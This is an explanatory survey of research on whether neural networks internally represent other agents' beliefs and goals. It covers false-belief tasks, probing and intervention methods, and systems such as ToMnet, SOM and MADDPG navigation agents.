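# Internal representations of other agents' beliefs and goals in AI systems

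## What it means for a system to represent another agent's belief or goal

Theory of mind is the capacity to treat others as agents with beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. Psychologists have tested children for it since the 1980s. AI researchers now look for something related inside neural networks: activity that encodes what another agent believes, wants or is about to do. Both groups rely on the false-belief task, in which an agent does not see a change in the world, so the right answer depends on the agent's outdated belief rather than the facts. In a 1983 experiment listed in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner showed children aged three to nine a protagonist who puts an object in one place and is absent when it is moved to another. The best-known version is the 1985 Sally-Anne experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues.

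Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the watching child where Sally will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket. According to a review by Rakoczy (2022), children younger than four systematically pick the box, where the marble really is, and children from around four answer correctly.

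Three things are easy to confuse: the marble's actual location (the box), Sally's belief about its location (the basket), and whatever in the child's head lets her answer. For a neural network in the child's place, the third is a large collection of numbers. The question is whether any part of that collection varies with Sally's belief, rather than with the marble's location or the words of the story.

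Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned the experiment into short text stories, in which Anne moves some milk from the fridge to the pantry. Anyone who enters the kitchen can see where the milk is. In the last of their three story types, Sally returns after Anne has gone, so Anne does not know that Sally has seen the milk in its new place. The right answers are these:

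| Question | Sally stays | Sally leaves before the move | Sally leaves, then returns unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for it? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

A network that always answers with the milk's current location correctly predicts where Sally will search in two of the three stories. One that always answers with the first location is right in the remaining story, which is the false-belief story. Correct answers on false-belief stories alone therefore show very little. None of the four networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested reached their standard of 95% accuracy across the whole set. When asked where Sally would search in the false-belief story, one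 of them typically answered correctly about half the time. The researchers then deliberately mislabelled the data so that both stories with a departure had the same answer to that question. The network's typical accuracy rose to nearly 100%, which showed that it could distinguish two kinds of story but not three. Those networks are long out of date, but the shortcut problem remains.

Goals raise a similar difficulty. According to Rakoczy, infants track other people's goals, and what they can see, from about nine months of age, years before they pass false-belief tasks. But a belief and a goal produce an action only in combination. Sally goes to the basket because she wants the marble and thinks it is there. A system that only has to predict her next step could represent that she will go to the basket without representing her belief or her goal. A claim about what a system represents therefore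 has to specify whether it is the agent's belief, goal or predicted action.

### Observers and participants

An outside observer can label other agents' beliefs, goals or traits. In AI research the observer is usually the experimenter, who wrote the story or runs the simulation and so knows what every character has witnessed. One of the 2018 networks was designed to track this. It kept a separate memory for each character and stored in it only the sentences about events at which that character was present.

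A participant, such as Anne, acts among the other agents and has only its own inputs to go on. To move the marble, Anne has to know where it is and whether her box has room, but Sally's belief matters to her only if she wants to keep the marble. If Sally watched the move through the keyhole, an observer who wrote that into the story can label Sally's belief correctly, but nothing in Anne's view of the room would reveal it. When researchers fail to find an observer's label inside a participant, the task may not have required that label, or the participant's inputs may not have contained it. In either case, the participant could still do its job well.

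### Activations, the residual stream and attention heads

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it produces an output. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, or hidden state. They change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training.

Many recent studies of represented beliefs concern transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains one running vector (an ordered list of numbers) at each token's position. This is the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

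h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention step alone. Because layers only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the original encoding of the token plus the sum of every contribution so far. Something that an early layer writes can stay available to a much later one.

The attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position it can access, and converts the matches into weights. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current stream. In typical language models, a head can access only the current position and earlier ones. At the end of "Where will Sally look for the marble?", for example, a head might place most of its weight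 on the word "basket" several sentences back and copy information about it forward. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) step transforms each position separately.

This backward-only access lets researchers distinguish a fact that a network represents unprompted from one that it computes only when asked. When the question comes after the story, the activations at the story's final word cannot depend on the question, so if they carry Sally's belief, the network worked it out without being asked. If the belief appears only at the question's tokens, the network may have stored only who was where and when, and then worked out the answer by going back over the text. The network could give the same answer in both cases. The difference matters in practice for a system that acts among other agents, such as a driving system, because nobody asks it in traffic what the next car intends. Rakoczy reviews a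 related debate in psychology over whether infants have an implicit theory of mind, which shows up in simplified non-verbal tasks and develops separately from the explicit kind. Some of the original findings have proved hard to replicate.

### Probes and the three tests

To find a label in a network's activations, researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression that predicts the label from the activations while the network stays fixed. For Sally, they might write a thousand stories and note where she believes the marble is in each. They would then run the network on every story and save the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position, such as the last word. They would fit the probe to 800 of these vectors and score it on the other 200. The held-out stories should preferably use different names and containers, because a probe can otherwise do well by picking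 up on familiar wording.

A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the saved vector, ŷ is the prediction, and W and b are the numbers that training adjusts. The function g puts the result into the right form. In a regression it does nothing, and in a classification it is usually the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities. When there are only two containers to choose from, the probe amounts to a single direction in the space of activations, and its prediction depends on how far h extends along that direction.

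A high score on held-out stories shows that the label can be decoded but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it. The label could be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later processing. A low score doesn't rule out the information being there, since it may be in a form too complicated for the probe. If a more powerful, nonlinear probe then succeeds, it may be working out the answer itself rather than reading it from the network.

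How much should be true before "represents" is the right word is partly a philosophical matter. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a standard for the neighbouring idea of understanding. On this account a system understands a property of its target when it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. Understanding then comes in degrees, with rote memorisation at the bottom. Freeborn stops short of applying the account to language models, for which a grasp of language and a grasp of the world would need separate evidence. Experimenters can work with something more modest, a set of three tests:

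1. The label is decodable from activations on held-out inputs, at a rate better than chance.
2. It is decodable beyond the floor, meaning better than simple features of the input can predict it without the network's activations.
3. Changing the representation changes what the system does, in the direction that the label implies.

Published work often reports the first and skips the second, even though the second takes little effort and can invalidate a result before anyone attempts the third.

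### Control tasks, floors and headroom

A probe's score can be misleading because the probe may have memorised the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by comparing a real task with a control task. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, which the word kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

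A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving it a selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could learn nonsense almost as well as grammar. With only ten hidden units, it still reached 97.2% on the real task, but its control score fell to 80.6%.

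The best control depends on which shortcut is likely. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes had to distinguish hidden states that worked when copied into another run from those that failed. The states came from successive points in a model's written reasoning, and earlier ones succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state was. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same point, and all 50 main probes outperformed it. In the Sally example, the equivalent would be to shuffle the belief labels among stories in which the marble ends up in the same container.

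Control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's deal with what the probe can memorise. They leave open how much the input gives away, and a probe could pass a control task easily while reading off something that a count of the words in the story would have revealed as well. For a goal, the usual giveaway is heading: an agent walking towards a door probably wants to go through it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a declared set of simple input features can achieve without the network. The ceiling is the best score that anything could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

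U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means it recovers everything there is to recover.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 stories with two containers. Sally's belief matches the marble's final location in 700 of them and doesn't in the other 300. A rule that always answers with the marble's final location is right 70% of the time, which is the floor. In 100 of the stories, it is unclear whether Sally saw the move, so even a perfect reader has to guess and gets half of those wrong, which puts the ceiling at 95%. A probe that scores 85% then has U = (85 − 70) / (95 − 70) = 0.60. If the belief matched the location in 900 stories instead and the ceiling stayed at 95%, the floor would rise to 90%. A probe that scored 91% would then have U = (91 − 90) / (95 − 90) = 0.20, which is much weaker evidence than the first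 probe's result despite the higher raw score.

The choice of simple features matters just as much. If the floor for the first set of stories used both the marble's final location and whether Sally ever leaves, it might reach 84%. It would not be perfect, because in some stories she leaves only after the move. The same probe at 85% would then have U = 0.09. Garg therefore recommends that researchers declare the features before they look at the probe's score and, where no single choice is obvious, report a series of progressively richer floors.

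Garg's re-analysis of published probes shows that the correction can support or undercut a probe's result. Othello-GPT is a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, in which a move can flip discs from one colour to the other. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty scores 0.74. A baseline that uses only who placed each disc, ignoring flips, scores 0.80, so U is −0.30. If the discs are instead labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe scores 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom. The activations do encode the board, but relative to the player about to move rather than by colour. Testing only an outside observer's labels can therefore miss what a system represents. For probes of a chatbot user's traits, Garg finds that word patterns in the conversation do about as well as the activations.

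Headroom can also disappear, and Garg separates two ways for that to happen. In stories where Sally never leaves, her belief always matches the facts, so the floor is as high as the ceiling. In stories that never reveal whether she was watching, the ceiling is no higher than the floor. No probe score could show belief tracking in either set. Raw scores can also drop because of the data. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the test data changed, because the new data contained less of the information. U stayed about level, at 0.78 and then 0.82. When the ceiling is unknown, as it often is in practice, Garg sets it to 1, which can only make U smaller. Garg also states that none of this tests whether the network uses what the probe finds.

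### Steering, patching and how they can mislead

Testing for use requires an intervention, a change made to the activations while the network runs. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, scaled by a strength α:

h̃ = h + αv

The direction can come from the weights of a trained probe. It can also be the mean activation over stories in which Sally believes the marble is in the basket, minus the mean over stories in which she believes it is in the box. If adding this direction makes the network more likely to answer "basket", the representation has some influence on the answer.

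Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, two stories might differ only in whether Sally is in the room when the marble moves. Researchers run the model on the story in which she stays and save the vector at some layer and position. They then run it on the story in which she leaves, replacing the vector at the same place with the saved one. If the answer flips from "basket" to "box", the saved vector contained something that the later layers use. To test a probe's direction in particular, researchers can copy only the part of the vector that lies along it. They can also delete that part and see whether performance suffers. If performance doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information in several places.

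A successful intervention is better evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common methods push activations into states that the network does not reach by itself. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Steering with a large α pushes activations out of the natural range more directly. Often this is harmless, because the unnatural part doesn't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious when the unnatural state activates a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs and happens to produce the expected answer.

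Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily that happens by planting such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions depended on them. In one task, the models had to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". The researchers applied an optimised form of patching that searches the activation space for the part whose replacement best produces the desired answer. When the more visible kinds of planted pathway were present, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through them. Measuring how far the altered activations lay from natural ones did not identify these false successes.

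Successful interventions depended on abnormal downstream activity much less often in the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes of one restricted search on a grammar task depended on it. The check can miss a pathway in which every single unit stays within its normal range. Still, the results suggest that an intervention found by searching for whatever flips the answer deserves more suspicion than a vector copied directly from a natural run.

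An intervention can also work through a mechanism the system normally uses and still be mislabelled. A direction fitted to "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" may partly represent the word "basket", and adding it would then push any answer towards that word. The other two questions in the Sally-Anne experiment provide a simple check. An intervention on Sally's belief should change the answer about where she will look, but not the answers about where the marble is and where it started. An intervention that passes could still be acting on something broader than belief, such as any outdated record. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes the false-photograph task, which psychologists use to test this possibility with an outdated Polaroid.

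## ToMnet: a network trained to predict other agents

ToMnet is a neural network trained only to predict what other agents will do from observations of their behaviour. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), and several later systems reuse its design. The agents it observed moved around gridworlds, 11-by-11 mazes with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Stepping on a coloured object consumed it and ended the episode.

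ToMnet was an observer that received the whole maze and every move, but not the agent's rewards, decision rule or identity. In each training example, it received some past episodes from one agent and had to predict what that agent would do in a new maze. The agent changed from one example to the next, so ToMnet had to learn to predict an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from little evidence, which is a form of meta-learning (learning to learn). Earlier systems had mostly started from a hand-written model of agents as roughly rational planners and inferred their goals from their actions.

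### How ToMnet makes a prediction

ToMnet has three parts, which train together. The character net reads the agent's past episodes, turns each one into a short vector and adds the vectors up:

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τ_N)

Here τ_j is the record of states and actions in past episode j, and f is a learned network. The sum is the character embedding, which had two or eight numbers in most of the experiments. It is meant to capture what stays the same about an agent, such as its preferred object.

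The mental state net reads the current episode up to the previous step, together with the character embedding:

e_mental = g(τ_current, e_char)

This mental state embedding has the same layout as the maze, with 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares, so it can hold information about particular places. If ToMnet represents an agent's beliefs, the embedding is the natural place to look for them, because what the agent has and hasn't seen depends on the current episode.

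The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode, and a map of where the agent is likely to spend its time. For the next action, the training loss is

L = −log π̂(a_t | x_t, e_char, e_mental)

where x_t is the current state, a_t is the action the agent actually took, and π̂ is the probability ToMnet gave it. A confident correct prediction has a loss near 0. A uniform guess among the five actions has a loss of log 5, or about 1.61.

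### What the embeddings separated

The simplest agents had no goals at all. Each chose its moves at random with fixed probabilities, which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A small α produces agents that nearly always make the same move, and a large α produces agents that vary their moves. For these agents there is a formula for the best possible prediction. After N observed moves, n of which were action a, the probability that the next move is a equals

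(n + α) / (N + 5α)

After seeing an agent step left once, an ideal observer would predict another step left with 96% probability if α = 0.01, but only 25% if α = 3. ToMnet's predictions came close to this ideal, and its two-number character embedding arranged the agents by how often they had taken each action.

Other agents planned the best route to a preferred object. The character embedding grouped these agents by preference, even when ToMnet was trained only to predict their next step. The researchers then penalized a fifth of the agents so heavily for each move that they generally took the closest object. ToMnet learned that a short walk to an object is weak evidence of a preference. If an agent went out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from any starting point. If the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted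 that it would take a nearby one again.

The most complex agents were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning. They had to reach a star and then consume their preferred object to get full reward. Some were blind, some saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120.

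The researchers at first found it hard to see any structure in the eight-number character embeddings. After they added a penalty for the information an embedding carried, two dimensions separated the three kinds of agent, two more separated the preferred objects, and the other four carried no information. For blind agents, the preference dimensions stayed at their default values because these agents' preferences don't show in their behaviour. The embeddings also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the right and one that followed them on the left.

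To find out how much the predictions depended on the embeddings, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained versions of ToMnet without them. They also took the full version and shuffled embeddings between examples, so that it made each prediction with an embedding from the wrong example. The losses on the new agents were as follows (lower is better):

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects consumed |
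|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Character embedding only | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Mental state embedding only | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Both, character shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| Both, mental state shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 |

Shuffling embeddings between examples shows that ToMnet uses both the character embedding and the mental state embedding. With the wrong character embedding, its predictions of the next action were worse than a uniform guess. But shuffling is a crude intervention because it replaces everything in an embedding at once. A mental state embedding from another example comes from a different maze, so predictions could get worse because of wrong information about the walls just as easily as wrong information about the agent's beliefs.

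### A Sally-Anne test in a gridworld

To create false beliefs, the researchers programmed the environment to shuffle the four coloured objects 10% of the time when an agent stepped on the star. The agent could detect the change only if it fell within its field of view. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, so it always had the new positions.

In the hand-built version of the test, an agent with memory and a 5-by-5 view prefers the blue object. It sees that object, but the researchers then force it along a path to the star. When it arrives, the objects either stay where they are or swap. If they stay, the best move is back to the left, towards the blue object. By lengthening the path, the researchers could move the swap out of sight, since a 5-by-5 window reaches only two squares in each direction. They measured the effect of the swap as the percentage fall in the probability of turning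 back:

Δ = 100% × [P(left, no swap) − P(left, swap)] / P(left, no swap)

For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 would give Δ = 75%. When the swap happened within two squares, the agents became much less likely to turn back. When it happened further away, their behaviour at that step did not change, and they headed for where the blue object had been. ToMnet predicted both patterns without being given the agents' range of sight.

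The researchers also ran a broader test on randomly generated mazes, using episodes in which the agent had already seen its preferred object. They measured how much a swap changed each agent's action probabilities, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Again the agents reacted to nearby swaps but not to unseen ones. ToMnet's predictions followed the same trend but had no sharp cutoff at the limit of the agents' vision, so it predicted some reaction to swaps that the agents could not have seen. It also correctly predicted that agents would adjust their course over the following steps, once they had a chance to discover the swap.

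When the population mixed agents with different fields of view, ToMnet had to infer each agent's range from its past episodes. It predicted that agents with a 9-by-9 view would react to more distant swaps than agents with a 3-by-3 view. It also reproduced the 3-by-3 agents' oddly strong reactions to swaps right next to them. Rabinowitz and colleagues suspect that these agents had to respond at once because a single step could take the object out of view.

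The researchers then trained a ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where no swap occurred. Its predictions in the swap test were qualitatively the same, which they found the most surprising result.

These tests all measure predicted actions, but in a further experiment ToMnet learned to predict the agents' beliefs directly. The researchers first trained the agents to report, at every step, the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' visible behaviour. It correctly predicted that a swap would change an agent's report if the agent could see it and not otherwise, though the boundary between the two cases was again blurred. Its character embeddings separated blind and 3-by-3 agents clearly, but barely separated 7-by-7 from 9-by-9 agents, whose past behaviour differed little.

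### Does a correct prediction need a belief inside?

Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet has implicitly learned that agents act on their own persistent beliefs about the world, even when those beliefs are false. The behavioural evidence is good, since the predictions held for new agents and for events absent from training. This evidence does not establish whether anything inside ToMnet represents an agent's beliefs.

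In *Mind the Gap*, a review of deep learning research on theory of mind, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) list ToMnet's test among those that a network could solve by a shortcut. The network might combine positions and distances without distinguishing what different agents know. They do not claim to have shown that ToMnet works this way, but the test's design makes the worry serious. An agent's view is a square window, so whether it can see a swap depends only on how far away the swap is. The rule "ignore changes more than two squares from the agent" therefore gives the right answer in every condition of the hand-built test. In the terms of Garg's floor and ceiling, distance alone perfectly predicts whether a 5-by-5 agent saw the swap, so a more sophisticated method could not do better.

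To use this rule to predict that the agent will turn back towards where the blue object used to be, ToMnet also needs that location or direction, which the current state of the maze no longer contains. The mental state embedding might record where the blue object was when the agent last saw it, which would be close to a belief. Or it might record only that the agent came from the left and is likely to go back. The hand-built test can't distinguish these possibilities, because the believed location was always back the way the agent had come.

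The results from training without swaps are ambiguous too. In those mazes, the objects never moved before the agent consumed one, so an agent's memory of an object was never wrong. ToMnet may have learned to track what each agent had seen and then applied this to swaps. It may instead have learned that distant squares usually have little effect on the next step of an agent with a small field of view. The blurred boundary fits the second explanation slightly better, though an imprecise record of what agents had seen would also blur the boundary.

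The experiment with explicit beliefs shows that the agents' behaviour and the maze contain enough information to predict the beliefs the agents would report. It doesn't show that a ToMnet trained only on actions infers those beliefs. As Rabinowitz and colleagues point out, the reports came from a separate output that read the same memory as the output that chose actions. The reports played no part in the agents' decisions, so they could differ from whatever drove the agents' behaviour. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) describes observer networks that learned to predict an actor's target, with or without also learning to represent its beliefs explicitly. All the architectures remained accurate when the actors tracked the world less precisely than those in training, so explicit belief training was not necessary for good predictions in that task.

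It is also unclear how far ToMnet's abilities generalise. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, note that ToMnet's training and test episodes came from the same distribution. Their benchmark adapts experiments with infants. In one task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects swap places. Infants expect the agent to follow the object rather than return to the old location. The researchers trained three ToMnet-inspired networks and counted how often each network's predictions fit the right ending better than the wrong one. The scores were 26.3%, 47.6% and 48.3%, where chance is 50%. The two networks near chance tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. The lowest-scoring network had learned to predict that the agent would return to the old location.

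These were not ToMnet itself, and the benchmark tests goals rather than beliefs. Still, they had learned their training tasks, including one in which agents consistently preferred one of two nearby objects. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents a solution with the structure of agents and trials built in by hand. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relays a related criticism by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

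A better test of belief would compare agents that differ only in what they have seen. For example, two agents with the same preference could miss the same swap, then reach the same square by different routes, only one of which passes the blue object's new location. The maze, their position and their original distance from the swap would be identical, but only one agent would have a false belief. Researchers could fit a probe to the mental state embeddings of a ToMnet trained only on actions, using the agents' own reports as labels. If the probe beat a baseline based on positions and distances, they could copy the part of the embedding along the probe's direction from one run into the other. ToMnet's predictions of the next move, the later route and the time spent near each location should then shift towards the newly believed location, while its prediction of which object the agent prefers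 should stay the same.

Aru and colleagues recommend probing a network and then removing what the probe finds, to see whether the network can still do the task. Rabinowitz and colleagues intervened only by shuffling whole embeddings. Later researchers have run such experiments on other systems. For example, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes probing for beliefs in the attention heads of language models that also process images or video, then intervening along the directions the probes found.

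### Building the model into an agent that acts

ToMnet never had to do anything with its predictions. For a participant, a model of another agent is worth having only if it leads to better actions, which also gives researchers a clear way to measure its value. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that works out its partner's goal by running its own policy from the partner's position. They call the method Self Other-Modeling (SOM). The agent chooses its actions with a network

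(π, V) = f(s_self, z_self, z̃_other)

where s_self is the state from its own position, z_self is its own goal and z̃_other is its current guess at the partner's goal. The outputs are action probabilities π and an estimate V of future reward. After the partner moves, the agent runs the same network with the roles reversed:

f(s_other, z̃_other, z_self)

It then adjusts the guess z̃_other, not the network's weights, to make the partner's actual move more probable. The inferred goal is therefore the one that would have led the agent itself to make that move. The method assumes the partner is much like the agent.

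In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each has a colour that the other doesn't know, and both receive the same reward:

R = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

An agent that knows only its own colour can't tell which of the other two to avoid. Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with an agent that had no model of its partner and with two that learned to predict the partner's next action. SOM scored higher than all three. It collected clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the unwanted colour, while the other three agents collected equal numbers of each. The two that predicted actions were right about half the time, but this didn't help them choose coins. An agent given the partner's true colour did best.

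SOM's advantage was also large in a competitive game, in which two agents needed overlapping sets of scarce ingredients. It won about 75–80% of games against the baselines, which won 15–20%, though it lost by a wide margin to an agent that knew its opponent's goal. SOM's lead was small in a third game, in which one agent had to hold open the door to the other's goal. Across the three games, SOM settled on the correct goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes, but it typically took longer in the door game, which left less time to use the answer.

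Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made belief prediction part of the reward. In their game, two cooperating agents try to stay close to a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks it is. Each agent's network has a layer that training pushes to match the facts, such as which landmark is the target. The values in this layer count as the agent's beliefs, and they can be wrong. Each agent also predicts the others' beliefs, and its total reward is

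r = r_task + λ r_ToM

where r_ToM is the negative of its average prediction error and λ sets how much that error matters.

When only the cooperating agents received the extra reward, their average score was 2.76, compared with 2.21 with belief layers alone and 1.89 with neither. When only the adversary received it, its score improved from −15.17 to −14.01. These results are preliminary, from five training runs in one simple environment. The cause of the gain is also unclear, because an agent can earn the extra reward either by predicting beliefs more accurately or by steering towards situations in which beliefs are easy to predict. Oguntola and colleagues did not test whether the agents' actions depended on the predictions.

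*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) adapts ToMnet for an agent that works with a teammate in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and serve soup. The adapted ToMnet is limited to what its own agent observes, and it takes that agent's role into account because teammates behave differently with different partners. It predicts the teammate's next action and what the teammate's reward favours. Its embeddings feed a second network, which generates plans for both players.

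Each agent played with teammates trained by reinforcement learning. In one condition it began with four recordings of the same kind of teammate, and in the other it had to learn during the game. The average task rewards, with 20 points for each soup served, were these:

| What guided the agent's plans, besides its observations | With recordings | Without recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 10.9 | 10.6 |
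| Its own role | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Its own role and ToMnet's embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

With recordings, the embeddings raised the reward by about two-thirds over knowing the role alone, though a pair of agents trained together scored 42.0. Without recordings, the version with embeddings was not significantly better than the agent with no such guidance. The adapted ToMnet gradually identified its teammates during these games, reaching an average probability of up to 0.89 for the correct role, but by then much of the episode had passed. Sequeira and colleagues also point out that both networks always had four recordings during training, so the planner never learned to use embeddings built from less evidence.

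Researchers designed all of these networks to model other agents, but specified different amounts of that model in advance. SOM has a dedicated input for the partner's goal, and Oguntola and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs during training, so finding that goal or those beliefs in the trained networks is unsurprising. The original ToMnet was trained only to predict behaviour, so its grouping of agents by preferred object emerged from training, as would any representation of what the agents had seen. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the possibility that models engineered or prompted for particular theory-of-mind tasks generalise poorly as a result.

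The alternative is to train an agent on task reward alone and then look for a model of its partner in its activations. The coin game suggests that such a model may not be there. The baseline without a built-in partner model was trained only on the game's reward and could always see its partner's position. It would have earned more by distinguishing its partner's colour from the unwanted one, but its choice of coins never showed that it could.

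## Navigation agents that must each cover a different target

In an early study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for representations of teammates' goals in agents trained only on task reward. The agents had no input, module or extra reward dedicated to modelling others. An extended version, published under the same title in 2022, added significance tests and a definition of "intention". The networks are tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 128 units each.

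The task comes from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Three agents and three landmarks start at random positions in a flat, continuous space. Within 25 time steps, the agents have to spread out so that each landmark has an agent on it. Nobody assigns the landmarks, so the agents have to settle who goes where as they move. The reward at each step is

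r = −Σ_i min_j d_ij − c

Here d_ij measures how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts the collisions at that step. If the nearest agents to the three landmarks are 0, 0.2 and 0.5 away and there is one collision, the reward is −1.7. (Matiisen and colleagues print the formula without the first minus sign, which would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks.)

Each agent observes 14 numbers: its own velocity (2) and position (2), and the positions of the landmarks (6) and of the other agents (4) relative to itself. It doesn't observe its teammates' velocities, and it has no memory, so it can't work out where they are heading by comparing their positions over time. Anything its hidden layers encode about a teammate's target has to come from the current observation.

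### How the agents train

Learning by trial and error is difficult in a group because an agent can make the right move and still lose reward through a teammate's mistake. Lowe and colleagues give the example of N agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they all match. If they start by choosing at random, the probability that a single trial moves learning in the right direction halves with each added agent. The teammates are also learning, so the same action in the same situation can have different results as training proceeds.

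Their solution, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), gives each agent two networks. The actor chooses the agent's action from its own observation, a_i = μ_i(o_i). The critic estimates future reward from everyone's observations and actions:

Q_i(o_1, …, o_N, a_1, …, a_N)

Training moves the critic's estimate toward the reward that follows plus its discounted estimate for the next step. It then adjusts the actor's weights so that the actor's actions get higher estimates from the critic. Because the critic receives the teammates' actions, it can distinguish a change in their behaviour from a change in the world.

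Only the actors run after training, so during an episode each agent has its own 14 numbers and nothing from its teammates' networks. Its weights may still reflect how those teammates usually behaved. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), MADDPG is no longer widely used, but many later methods have adopted the centralised critic.

### Decoding a teammate's target

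Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents for 100,000 episodes, froze them and recorded another 4,000. They fitted linear probes to predict which landmark each agent would be covering at the final step. They used one agent's activations at a time and fitted a separate probe for each of the 25 steps. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the agent's observations and to its actions.

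Ordinary MADDPG made the probing task misleadingly easy because agents developed preferences for particular landmarks. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its target almost perfectly by always outputting "landmark 3". Landmarks are numbered by their place in the agent's list of inputs, because their locations changed every episode. The researchers based their main results on agents trained with a modified scheme, described below, that weakened these preferences.

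In the 2018 results, probes on the first hidden layer predicted teammates' targets with 50–70% accuracy, where chance is 33%. The 2022 version, which used cross-validation, reports 55–80%. Accuracy rose over the episode but was already above chance at the first step. Probes on the second layer were less accurate, and probes on the observations and actions stayed close to chance. The agent's own target was generally easier to decode than its teammates' targets, as expected, since the same activations determine where it goes.

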